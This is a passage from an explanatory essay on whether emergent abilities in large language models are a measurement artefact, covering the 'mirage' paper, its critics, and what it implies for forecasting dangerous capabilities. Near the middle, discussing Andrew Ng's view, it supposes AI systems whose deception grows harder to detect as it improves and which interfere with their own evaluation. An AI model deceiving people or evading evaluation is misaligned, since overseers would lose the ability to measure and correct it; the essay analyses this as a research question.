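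### Two simplifications in the formula

Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but they keep it because the resulting curves look similar to the published jumps.

The assumption that mistakes are independent matters for exact match but not for edit distance, since the average number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$ however the mistakes are related. Suppose a model gets half of its tokens right, but its mistakes always come together, so that each five-token answer is either completely right or completely wrong. Its exact-match score is then 50%, instead of the 3.1% it would be if the mistakes were independent. In this extreme case exact match equals $p$, so it rises no more sharply than per-token accuracy.

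Later experiments confirm that errors in long answers aren't independent. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat a simple operation many times, for example replacing letters or adding the digits of long numbers. Independent errors at a constant rate would make the success rate fall exponentially with length. The data ruled this out for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy was nearly perfect on short problems, then collapsed at a length that ranged from 7 to 344 steps.

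Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three reasoning models on about 200,000 prompts and also found that the independent-error formula fitted poorly. They suggest that small errors build up in the attention mechanism, which determines how much weight the model gives to each earlier token, until they cross a threshold. A two-parameter formula based on this idea fitted nearly everything except ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They think that model may use different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fitted its addition results too once they told the model which method to use.

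*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that accuracy on ordinary long text instead falls much more slowly than $p^L$ implies, because most errors occur at a few key tokens and the other tokens become easier to predict as context builds up.

These experiments don't refute the formula for GPT-3's short sums. They use models that reason at length before answering, and they vary the length of the problem for one model, whereas the mirage paper varies the size of the model. A collapse at a particular length could even make strict scoring more misleading. If better models collapse at greater lengths, the score on problems of any fixed length will rise sharply when the collapse point moves past that length.

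The other simplification is the single power law, and GPT-3's results don't fit it well. If exact match equals $p^L$, then

$$-\ln(\text{exact match}) = L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The left-hand side should therefore also follow a power law, regardless of the answer's length or how the tokenizer splits it. For OpenAI's three-digit addition scores, it falls by 28% over a 54-fold increase in model size, from 6.5 at 125 million parameters to 4.7 at 6.7 billion. It then falls to 2.5 at 13 billion and 0.2 at 175 billion. The exponent is about −0.08 up to 6.7 billion parameters and close to −1 after that.

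So something sped up at around 7 to 13 billion parameters, beyond what exact match would do to a single power law. The speedup could come from how the model chooses its answers rather than from a sudden change inside it. If the model always outputs its most likely answer, for instance, answering involves a step function, as scoring does. But because of the speedup, the formula shows only how smooth improvement could produce a jump, not that it produced GPT-3's. The paper relies on its experiments to show that.

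### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

In their first experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3 and InstructGPT (versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions), because these models were said to have emergent abilities and the public could query them. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

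The "mirage" paper predicted that switching to a metric like edit distance would make the improvement look gradual. It also predicted that, with enough test questions, even the small models would get some answers exactly right. Finally, it predicted that accuracy would fall roughly geometrically with answer length, as in $p^L$, where $p$ is the chance of getting each token right and $L$ is the number of tokens, while edit distance would grow roughly in proportion to length.

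The "mirage" paper reports that all three predictions held. When the researchers required exact answers, the models appeared to gain arithmetic ability suddenly on answers of four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. They then generated more questions and found that every model, including the smallest, beat chance.

The rescoring is the paper's most direct evidence, because it changes only the metric and keeps the outputs fixed. But it can't establish much about the shape of the curve, because OpenAI's interface offered only four model sizes at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, and the 13-billion-parameter model, the size at which GPT-3 was said to learn addition, falls between them. Four points can show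 that the small models were improving before the jump, but they can't rule out an abrupt change between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

Berti and colleagues also see irregularities in the edit-distance curves that Schaeffer and colleagues call smooth. They point out that Schaeffer and colleagues offer no error bounds or statistical tests for their claim that the results "qualitatively match" the formula.

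They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one edit away but wrong by 7,000. Edit distance is therefore a poor way to decide whether a model can be trusted with sums. This flaw matters less for the mirage paper's purpose, which was to find out whether the outputs were changing before any answers became correct.

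Berti and colleagues' last objection is to the charts. Schaeffer and colleagues used more test data to show that accuracy improves smoothly, and plotted it on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as one from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues ask whether going from 10% to 100% isn't a significant jump. It is for anyone who wants to use the model, but a forecaster can extend a steady trend on a logarithmic axis and can't extend a row of zeros. The two sides are partly arguing about different properties, since a rise can be both steep and predictable.

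### The BIG-bench meta-analysis

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query the other model families, so they reanalysed published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that a real emergent ability should appear under any reasonable metric, while jumps created by the choice of metric should appear under only a few.

To find possible jumps automatically, they used BIG-bench's measure of "breakthroughness", which they call the emergence score. If $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$ are the results of models in order of size, it is

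$$\text{emergence score} = \frac{s\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

where $s$ is +1 if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst one, and −1 if it comes from a smaller model. In other words, it divides the total change by the size of a typical step. A curve that is flat apart from one big jump has a tiny typical step, so it gets a high score. BIG-bench's linearity measure, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) sets out beside it, is the same except that it uses the mean of the squared steps instead of the median, and a single big step makes the mean much larger.

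For example, OpenAI's three-digit addition results span about 80 percentage points with a typical step of 0.25 points, so their emergence score is 321. GPT-3's results on the rotated-word puzzles improved steadily, and their score is only 7.1.

On this measure, at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence for any task and model family, and many of those were nonlinear or discontinuous.

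Berti and colleagues think the test was too strict. They report that its cut-off was 100, though Schaeffer and colleagues' text doesn't state one. In Berti and colleagues' example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The last step looks like a jump, but the emergence score is 8.5, which is the 85-point range divided by the median step of 10 points. Berti and colleagues suggest that emergence scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably count as emergent too, but their own example would still score too low.

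Lowering the cut-off wouldn't fix the measure, because the meaning of a given score depends on the number of models. A perfectly straight rise scores 3 with four models and 7 with eight, so a score of 8.5 is high for a family of four but unremarkable for a family of eight.

The emergence score also depends on how noisy the results are. A score of 100 requires the typical step between models to be no more than a hundredth of the total change, which is at most one percentage point. On a 100-question test, a model whose true score is 5% will typically be off by about 2 points by chance, so a real jump could easily fall short of the cut-off. Exact string match often gives weak models a score of exactly zero, which makes the steps between them tiny and the emergence score huge. The measure is therefore more likely to flag a jump under exact string match than under a metric where weak models' scores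 vary by chance, which is a problem for a study testing whether jumps depend on the metric.

A high emergence score only suggests a jump, so Schaeffer and colleagues also used hand-labelled data. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists the 67 BIG-bench tasks that showed emergence. These cases involved only 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of the cases involved either multiple choice grade or exact string match.

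That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used each metric. If most BIG-bench tasks used those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Several of the other metrics, such as a "gender minority bias score", look as if they were made for one or a few tasks, so few jumps could have appeared under them. A stronger test would compare the share of tasks that look emergent under each metric.

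Wei and colleagues had earlier found that on three tasks, the jump appeared even under metrics that give partial credit. But such metrics can still exaggerate small differences. In simulations in the mirage paper's appendix, two common ones, ROUGE-L-Sum and BLEU, fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for instance from 5% to 10%.

BLEU can score even a perfect answer as zero. It compares single words and runs of two, three and four words with a reference text, then takes the geometric mean of the four results, so a zero for any one length makes the whole score zero. For example, the output "hello there general" scores zero against an identical reference because it contains no run of four words. This also weakens Steinhardt's example of few-shot translation, since he measured the improvement in BLEU.

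In the last part of their analysis, Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored outputs that BIG-bench had made available from Google's LaMDA models. On tasks where LaMDA seemed to jump under multiple choice grade, the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score. This is a better test than counting metrics, because it compares two metrics on the same task and the same models, but it is small. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks, because a fourth, on Swahili and English proverbs, didn't look emergent to them under either metric. Wei lists that task among eight on which LaMDA showed emergence, so even here people disagree about what counts as a jump.

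Schaeffer and colleagues add that some jumps may be flukes. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, and anyone who looks through that many curves will probably find a few that rise suddenly by chance. (They put the number of combinations at around a million, but these figures multiply to 88,000.)

### Creating jumps in vision models

In the remaining experiments, the authors instead tried to produce apparent emergent abilities by choosing harsh metrics. They used vision models because they had not seen anyone report emergent abilities in them.

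They trained small networks called autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of photographs called CIFAR100. As the networks got larger, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly. Then they defined a new metric, the share of images whose error is below a cut-off $c$:

$$\text{Reconstruction}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 < c\right]$$

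Here $x_i$ is an image, $\hat{x}_i$ is its reconstruction, and the bracket equals 1 if the error is below $c$ and 0 otherwise. For some values of $c$, the networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images.

The "mirage" paper showed a similar effect with handwriting. Transformers (the kind of network behind large language models) got steadily better at classifying single handwritten characters as they grew. When the researchers gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly, the curve looked like an emergent ability. An older type of network that reads handwritten digits showed the same effect when it had to get every digit in a set right, especially when the researchers left out some of the model sizes.

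In a 2024 interview with AIhub, Miranda, the paper's second author, compared changing the metric to an intervention. In the language-model experiments, replacing a harsh metric with a softer one removed the jump, while in the vision experiments, replacing a soft metric with a harsher one produced a jump.

This is good evidence that a metric alone can create the appearance of a jump. It is weaker evidence of how often that happened in language models, because the authors chose the metrics and cut-offs to produce a jump. A network that really changed abruptly could produce the same curve.

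### What the authors claimed

Schaeffer and colleagues made more modest claims in the published paper than in the preprint. In the preprint, they wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In May 2023, Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they wrote that metric choice was "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities".

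The published version also treats rival explanations differently from the preprint. One, from Ethan Caballero and colleagues, is that performance follows a power law with breaks in it, so some jumps are real. The preprint contrasts this with its own view. The published version accepts that both could be right, with some abilities appearing abruptly and others only seeming to. It also calls an idea from Eric Michaud and colleagues "very interesting". They propose that networks learn many separate skills, or "quanta", and that a task may need several of them, so only a larger network is likely to have them all.

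Both versions of "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" state that nothing in the paper should be read as claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. The paper's conclusion covers some previously reported jumps, for a fixed task and a fixed family of models. An appendix to the published version distinguishes these jumps from grokking, which the paper doesn't try to explain.

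The published version adds two more limitations. First, several models with claimed emergent abilities, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, were private, so the authors couldn't collect and rescore the models' answers. Second, the best metric may depend on what people want from a model. Human judgements of quality might themselves have a threshold below which improvements make almost no difference, and the authors knew of no study that had measured this.

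## Which safety claims the reanalysis reaches, and the first replies

In their introduction, Schaeffer and colleagues write that emergent abilities raise the possibility of larger models one day acquiring dangerous capabilities "without warning", and they cite four works for this worry. One is *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, the early 2022 essay in which Steinhardt predicted more phase transitions. Another is *Detecting Emergent Behavior* by Dan Hendrycks, whose earlier list of research problems had included "emergent hazardous capabilities". The other two are posts by Victoria Krakovna and three co-authors that refine the idea of the sharp left turn.

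Some of these safety claims do not depend on benchmark jumps. Most of Steinhardt's historical examples were gradual, and Soares had based his argument for the sharp left turn on human evolution. Schaeffer and colleagues examine neither argument. They end their paper with lessons for research practice, such as choosing metrics carefully, using enough test questions and giving outsiders access to models. They do not say what the result means for dangerous capabilities.

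### What the result does to each safety claim

The reanalysis most weakens the claim that scores jump because models change suddenly. On GPT-3's arithmetic and a few BIG-bench tasks, the outputs were already improving before the usual score rose. Exact-match accuracy would jump whether the model had changed suddenly or gradually, so the jump alone doesn't show which happened. For tasks that nobody has rescored, this removes a reason to believe in sudden changes, but it isn't evidence against them.

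The reanalysis does less to weaken the claim that nobody can predict the jumps. A smooth measure helps forecasters only if they pick it before the larger model exists, extend its trend correctly and know what value corresponds to success. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted how existing models would score with a different metric, more questions or longer answers, but they did not forecast the performance of any new model. They call the improvement predictable because it follows a regular curve, not because anyone forecast it. CSET similarly notes that researchers developed the smooth metrics only after discovering the jumps.

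Warning also requires someone to track the right capability, in enough models, early enough to act on the results. CSET's example is an experiment by the research organisation RAND, in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours writing and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with a language model's help and some without. The models of the time didn't seem to help. But it took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run the experiment, and CSET doubts that any easy, continuous measure would show at what scale a later model would start to help. Even if the ability to help with such plans grew smoothly, a test that takes a year could miss most of the growth.

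The reanalysis mostly doesn't affect the claim that models sometimes reorganise abruptly on the inside, because Schaeffer and colleagues looked at the outputs of finished models. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a Windows on Theory blog post arguing that not all emergence is a mirage, describes a jump in OpenAI's original GPT. The model classified a sentence's sentiment by whether it assigned "very positive" or "very negative" the higher probability of coming next, and its performance improved sharply at some point in training. This test also has a threshold, because the answer changes when one probability overtakes the other. The metric might therefore explain this jump too, but someone would have to check. Even if the two probabilities changed smoothly, the network that produced them could still have changed rapidly.

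To test the sharp left turn, researchers would need to measure how far a system's capabilities and its alignment each generalise. The mirage paper's tasks each cover a narrow skill, and none measures alignment. If capabilities spread gradually, developers would have more chances to notice that alignment was failing to keep up. But Soares expected AIs to do well on alignment tests until the turn, so smoother capability curves would not refute his argument.

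The reanalysis also provides little evidence about whether AI progress as a whole is continuous, because it compares models of one design that differ mainly in size. A sudden jump in the field could come from a new training method, or from a company spending far more than anyone had before, and a comparison within one family of models can't detect either.

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher who shared the "mirage" preprint on LessWrong on 2 May 2023, called it some evidence against the view that "understanding is discontinuous" and that important abilities will suddenly click together. He considered this view one of the main intuitions behind "foom", a scenario in which an AI goes from modest to overwhelming abilities very quickly. Another commenter thought the evidence was very weak. It is unlikely to be strong, since two kinds of arithmetic problem and a few BIG-bench tasks are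 a small sample of what people mean by understanding.

Barnett also had a more practical reason for caring about the result. If abilities are predictable, he wrote, researchers can forecast dangerous ones instead of being surprised, which strengthens the case for building many benchmarks and measuring how scores change with scale. He treated predictability as something researchers would have to work for, although several public accounts assumed they already had it.

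### How the result reached a wider public

Stanford HAI published its article about the preprint ten days after the preprint appeared. The article opens with the fear that a bigger model might unleash an unpredictable and possibly malevolent actor, and quotes the open letter calling for a pause. It then suggests that we can perhaps set that particular concern aside. It also states in a heading that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) will be foreseeable. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that AGI might have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

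The experiments don't support a conclusion that broad. To predict AGI with the paper's method, someone would need a smooth measure of general ability and would have to know what score counts as AGI. Schaeffer and colleagues had smooth measures for tasks like four-digit addition, where the right answer and what counts as a near miss are both clear.

The article also confuses two ideas when it says that emergent properties are sometimes called "sharp left turns" because of the sharp change on the graphs. Soares's sharp left turn is an event in which an AI becomes capable in many fields at once and stops being aligned, not the shape of a line on a chart. A reader who relied on the article might reasonably think that Schaeffer's rescoring of arithmetic results had refuted Soares.

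A smaller problem is the article's report that 25 of 29 metrics showed continuous, linear growth in ability (the published paper counts 39 metrics, at most 5 of which showed possible emergence). Schaeffer and colleagues had found only that the 25 metrics had no high emergence scores, which can happen without any growth. For example, five models of increasing size that score 20, 22, 19, 21 and 20% have an emergence score of −1.5, far too low to count as a jump, but their scores don't grow with size.

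Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, applied the result to deception in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024). He compared the harsh metrics to a combination lock, which opens only if every digit is right.

Ng then argued that AI's ability to deceive will grow gradually, as a person's does. As an example, he described a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter told her three-year-old brother to say she was in the bathroom when she was in the closet, but whispered so loudly that Ng heard her. He was confident that people would see AI deception coming well in advance and have plenty of time to stop it, as long as they kept monitoring their systems and red-teaming them (deliberately trying to make them misbehave).

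The condition about monitoring makes Ng's view more careful than his title. But deception is an awkward example. Ng could notice his children's attempts only because they failed, and an observer sees less as a deceiver gets better. The mirage paper does not address abilities that interfere with their own measurement.

Gradual improvement also doesn't imply that people have plenty of time. The mirage paper plots performance against the number of parameters rather than the date, so the time available depends on how quickly developers increase that number. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was very large.

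Ng's own example shows that steady progress can still surprise people. He wrote that when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol, the result surprised the public even though it followed many years of gradual improvement. Gwern had disputed in 2021 that the progress was gradual. He argued that Go programs using the older method, Monte Carlo tree search, were no longer improving much, and that the trend continued only because someone found a new approach.

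The result reached the US Congress on 14 December 2023, when six leading members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Office of Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute, which President Biden had ordered that October and which would fund outside research. The members requested a briefing and wanted NIST to award the money transparently and hold recipients to normal scientific standards. They complained that AI safety findings were often self-referential and that researchers in the field disagreed about its scope and definitions.

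CSET reports that the committee, referring to the mirage paper, also described emergence as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". This claim went well beyond the cautious wording of the paper's published version. "Rigorous statistical analysis" is also a strange description, since Berti and colleagues later criticised the paper for its lack of statistical tests.

Elsewhere in the letter, the members warned that developing good new tests of AI trustworthiness could take years. If they were right, finding smooth measures of dangerous capabilities might also take years, and until someone found them, debunking the jumps would not give anyone more warning.

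### Whether the exact answer is what matters

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 survey of emergent abilities, defended the concept within months. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under softer metrics but denies that this makes emergence less significant. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. Wei thinks partial credit for 37 would be a poor measure of whether the model can add, and that any rule for how much to give would be arbitrary. He adds that researchers work to improve whatever a benchmark measures, so it should measure what people want.

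This is a good reason to report exact-match scores, but a weak objection to the mirage paper. CSET notes that the paper never disputed that all-or-nothing metrics may be more useful in practice. It examined what had happened to the outputs before the score rose.

The distinction matters more for dangerous capabilities than for arithmetic. A commenter on Barnett's post observed that we might be fine with an AI that can design 90% of a pathogen and dead with one that can design 100%. The harsh metric is then the right one for deciding how dangerous a model is, but it is bad for noticing that danger is approaching, so evaluators also need a continuous metric. The same commenter saw the paper as a hopeful sign for people trying to detect deception, because it encourages them to look for continuous measures that correlate with the outcome they fear instead of assuming that it will come without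 warning.

Even the flat part of an exact-match curve can be dangerous if a user can try again cheaply. If a model succeeds at some harmful task 1% of the time, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

An evaluator who ran the same task 100 times would still have a 37% chance of seeing no successes and concluding that the model couldn't do it. In this case the mirage paper's less famous point, that small tests make weak models look completely incapable, may matter more than its point about metrics. (Attempts aren't always cheap, of course. Someone who has to carry out a physical experiment to find out whether the model's answer was right can't do it 100 times in an afternoon.)

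Barnett questioned whether exact match was such a natural metric. He could easily imagine wanting to give a model partial credit even without having heard of emergence. Teachers often mark only the final answer, but he thought they did so because detailed marking takes a lot of work and they can't see the probabilities in a student's head, as researchers can with a model. He conceded that multiple choice grade was fairly natural, but thought exact string match was less so and didn't find jumps under it very interesting.

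Wei also answered two objections that Schaeffer and colleagues had not relied on much. One was some critics' claim that the jumps came from plotting model size on a logarithmic axis. Wei replotted one of the survey's arithmetic charts on a linear axis and still saw a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also argued that a logarithmic axis is the sensible default because developers increase model size by multiples. Each PaLM model, for example, was about eight times as large as the one before it.

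Other critics said that the curves would look smooth if researchers trained enough models of intermediate sizes. Nobody expects a model with 1,000,000 parameters to guess at random and one with 1,000,001 to score 90%. Wei called this reasonable in theory but replied that researchers don't have models at such fine intervals. Even if they did, he said, the score would stay flat up to some size and then start to rise, and nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part.

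With that answer, Wei gave up most of the claim that emergence is instantaneous but kept the claim that it is unpredictable, which matters more to someone worried about missing warnings. He noted that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, but said that nobody could predict other behaviours even from a model trained with half the compute.

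### Whether smooth metrics had predicted anything

Wei agreed that a smooth "surrogate" metric would be very significant if it let researchers predict the score they care about. But he had seen no substantial evidence of such a metric, and his own team's loss curves had not made that prediction possible. He wanted to see whether someone could use the accuracy and loss of several small models to predict a large model's loss, and then use that loss to predict its exact-match score.

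GPT-3's three-digit addition scores show how badly this can go. Suppose that someone had seen only the six smallest models, up to 6.7 billion parameters, and had extended their trend with the mirage paper's formula and the exponent of about −0.08 that fits them. Starting from the 6.7-billion-parameter model's value of 4.7, the forecast for the 175-billion-parameter model is

$$-\ln(\text{exact match}) \approx 4.7 \times \left(\frac{175}{6.7}\right)^{-0.08} \approx 3.6$$

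or a score of about 3%. The model actually scored 80%.

This test is rough and somewhat unfair, because the six models got so few sums right that their scores are noisy, and a forecaster who could see the probabilities of individual digits would have had much better data. Still, GPT-3's addition is the best-known example of a jump, and the paper's simplest formula, given only the smaller models' scores, would have missed it almost completely.

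Small exponents also make it hard to predict when an ability will arrive. With an exponent of −0.08, a model family whose loss is 5% lower than forecast reaches a given level of accuracy at about half the expected size, and one whose loss is 20% lower reaches it at about a sixteenth. A forecast of the loss can therefore be close while the date it implies for a capability is years off. With an exponent of −1, the same 20% error would only lower the threshold to 80% of the expected size.

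Gwern made a more general version of the objection on LessWrong. He found emergence interesting because it appeared under natural metrics such as accuracy, which people had chosen before they knew how the results would scale and which often correspond to real-world rewards. Nobody had designed the BIG-bench tasks to show jumps. Researchers chose the smooth metrics after they knew where the jumps were, and used a different metric for each one. He considered this retrodiction, or fitting an explanation to known results, and objected to people advertising it as a way to predict emergence.

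Barnett had been replying to someone who thought that a smooth S-shaped curve could reasonably count as emergent, since with the right transformation anyone can make a curve look straight. He answered that the same trick can make a straight line look like a jump, which would make claims of emergence trivial. What mattered to him was whether people could see an ability coming. He compared two claims about hacking:

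- Language models will suddenly become competent hackers at $10^{28}$ training operations.
- Language models will suddenly become competent hackers at some amount of training compute that nobody can predict.

Both worried him, but he would be far more worried if the second were true.

He was right that the two situations are very different, but a transformation found afterwards doesn't show which of them we are in. Another commenter noted that being able to straighten a curve is wildly different from being able to predict it. If $f(N)$ is any score that rises steadily with model size $N$, applying its inverse $f^{-1}$ gives back $N$, which is a straight line, but nobody can write down $f^{-1}$ without already knowing the scores of the large models.

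A further comment pointed out that S-curves are very hard to forecast before their steepest point, and the mathematics explains why. A common S-curve is the logistic function

$$f(x) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(x - x_0)}}$$

where $K$ is the level at which it flattens out and $x_0$ is the point where it is steepest. When $x$ is well below $x_0$, this is almost exactly $K e^{-x_0} e^{x}$. The early data reveal only the product $K e^{-x_0}$, so a curve that will level off at 10% soon looks the same as one that will climb to 100% a bit later. A forecaster who knows that the ability must eventually reach 100% avoids this ambiguity, but only by assuming that the real curve is logistic, which nobody guarantees.

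Barnett proposed his own test. He expected most benchmarks to keep showing progress without jumps if researchers kept using token edit distance and the Brier score. This would partly refute the charge of fitting curves after the fact, because it would show that the metrics weren't specially chosen for the 2022 results. His test is easier to pass than Wei's, though, because a metric can improve smoothly with every new model without helping anyone predict when exact answers will become reliable. About two and a half years after the paper came out, someone returned to the thread to ask what anyone had successfully predicted with the smooth metrics since then.

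Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised a related objection in Quanta Magazine. She said the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense. She is right about when, but the paper does give some guidance about which metrics, since its formula implies steeper rises under stricter scoring. Sanmi Koyejo, the paper's senior author, told Quanta that the transition is much more predictable than people give it credit for. That claim goes beyond anything he and his co-authors had forecast.

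Some LessWrong readers looked for other explanations, and one came to think that most emergent capabilities were really data contamination, meaning that the models had seen the test questions or close copies of them in training. This reader quoted someone who was surprised that small models scored between 25 and 50% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, the day after it took place. That person searched the web for three of the problems and found identical or very similar ones already online. Memorised answers can make a model look more capable than it is, which is a serious problem for anyone using benchmarks to forecast abilities. But contamination doesn't seem to explain GPT-3's ability to add, since Brown and colleagues found very few of the test problems in its training data.

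### From smooth curves to the abilities people worry about

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, saw some value in the paper, but his reaction was much like Gwern's and Yudkowsky's response to the perplexity charts in 2021. He didn't know what to do with a straight line on an abstract graph without knowing how it related to concrete tasks. He could not say at what perplexity a model would be able to rework a large codebase without help, develop new pathogens or improve its own training process.

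Barnett replied that the result helped here. With a good benchmark for hacking, people could adjust the metric and predict how much scale a model would need to reach a given level, before anyone built it. Habryka said that he had never seen this work. Whenever he had seen people try it, either the scores weren't very smooth or they stopped tracking performance on the real task at an unexpected time. He added that he hadn't seen anyone try very hard, that most of his evidence came from forecasts about games, and that he had only skimmed the paper.

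Barnett asked for examples, particularly of a benchmark failing to reflect the task it was meant to represent. Habryka later apologised that finding the charts he remembered was taking too long, and gave a few quick recollections instead, so it remained unclear how often this happens. The two did partly agree. Barnett thought there were few good benchmarks even for mathematics, let alone hacking, because people had put little effort into making them. He thought existing benchmarks mostly measured things that weren't useful, and he took the paper to show that progress on those was smooth.

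Barnett and Habryka could both be right, because Barnett's claim is conditional on having a good benchmark, and in 2023 nobody had one for the abilities Habryka listed. The arithmetic experiments couldn't help with this, because a test of addition directly measures the ability in question. Hacking into a well-defended network involves finding weaknesses, reacting to defenders and recovering from mistakes, and scores on practice exercises might improve smoothly without measuring whichever of these turns out to be decisive.

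One commenter suggested forecasting abilities from the order in which they appear, which doesn't require a smooth metric. Abilities might tend to appear in a fixed order. For example, language models seem to learn syntax before semantics, and AIs trained to move around in simulated worlds might learn that objects continue to exist when out of sight before they learn harder things. If the order held across systems, researchers could use each milestone to anticipate the next. The commenter had become less confident in this approach for language models, because the order probably depends heavily on the kind of training data.

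Researchers also disagreed about whether the smooth curves were as widespread as the paper's title implied. An otherwise sympathetic LessWrong commenter said the title and abstract overclaimed, since small models can't do chain-of-thought reasoning or learn from a few examples. The commenter was using "emergent" to mean "present only in larger models", and Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that some abilities are emergent in this sense. Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, raised an objection that does apply to their argument. He told Quanta that the paper was good at separating the steps of a multi-step task, but that other studies had found jumps even on one-step predictions and continuous metrics. Wei likewise pointed to a BIG-bench task on phonetic transcription where the loss itself has a large kink.

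Xia Hu, a computer scientist at Rice University, went further and told Quanta that larger models would inevitably borrow knowledge from other tasks and models. Even if better metrics explained away the current jumps, he said, they probably wouldn't explain future ones. This is a guess about future systems, and one could equally argue, as Christiano had about deception, that combining many skills tends to smooth progress. Tamkin, more modestly, hoped the debate would push researchers to build a science of prediction so that the next generation of models would not surprise them.

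## Jumps that remain when the metric is continuous

If a metric creates a jump, switching to a continuous metric should remove it. This removed the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic and a few BIG-bench tasks, but researchers have also found abrupt changes in continuous measures, including the loss. Some of these changes appear between models of different sizes and others appear while a single network trains, a difference that matters a lot for forecasting.

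### Exam scores that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

Wei's phonetic transcription task is one example, because the loss curve itself has a kink. But this is one curve for one task, and any point on it could come from a model that turned out unusually well or badly.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* describes a much larger test by Zhengxiao Du and three colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. They plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size. The points from all three models fell on roughly the same curve, so a small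 model trained long enough to reach a given loss did about as well as a bigger one that reached it sooner.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of maths word problems). Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and none made clear progress on these four.

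Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics to test whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused the jump. The probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed flat, then rose at the same loss threshold as accuracy. The Brier score, here the sum of the squared errors on all four options (lower is better), improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this wasn't progress on the exam. A model that is always certain the answer is A will score 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% will score 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the questions. The models only beat 0.75 once their loss had passed the threshold.

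This is the reverse of the problem described in the mirage paper, because here a continuous metric makes a flat ability look like steady progress. Du and colleagues think this happened in the mirage paper itself. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options when they rescored LaMDA. If so, guessing would score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. They make a similar objection to a study by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, who found that models' perplexity on correct BIG-bench answers fell smoothly. Perplexity on wrong answers was falling too, and the two diverged only towards the end of training.

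A model can be more accurate than chance and still have a worse Brier score than the guessing baseline. For example, a model that is always certain but right only 40% of the time scores 1.2. This doesn't support the claim of smooth improvement on MMLU and C-Eval, because accuracy and the probability of the correct option were also at chance before the threshold.

The result has other weaknesses. Du and colleagues didn't try continuous metrics on GSM8K, where a model has to get a whole chain of reasoning right, so compounding errors might explain the flat stretch there. On the exams, scores climbed gradually once they started to rise, instead of jumping suddenly.

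Du and colleagues propose to redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher training loss and present in models with lower loss. They write the score, with guessing set to zero, as

$$\text{score}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ rises as the loss falls. If the amount of training data is fixed and the loss follows a scaling law $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, the ability appears at a model size of

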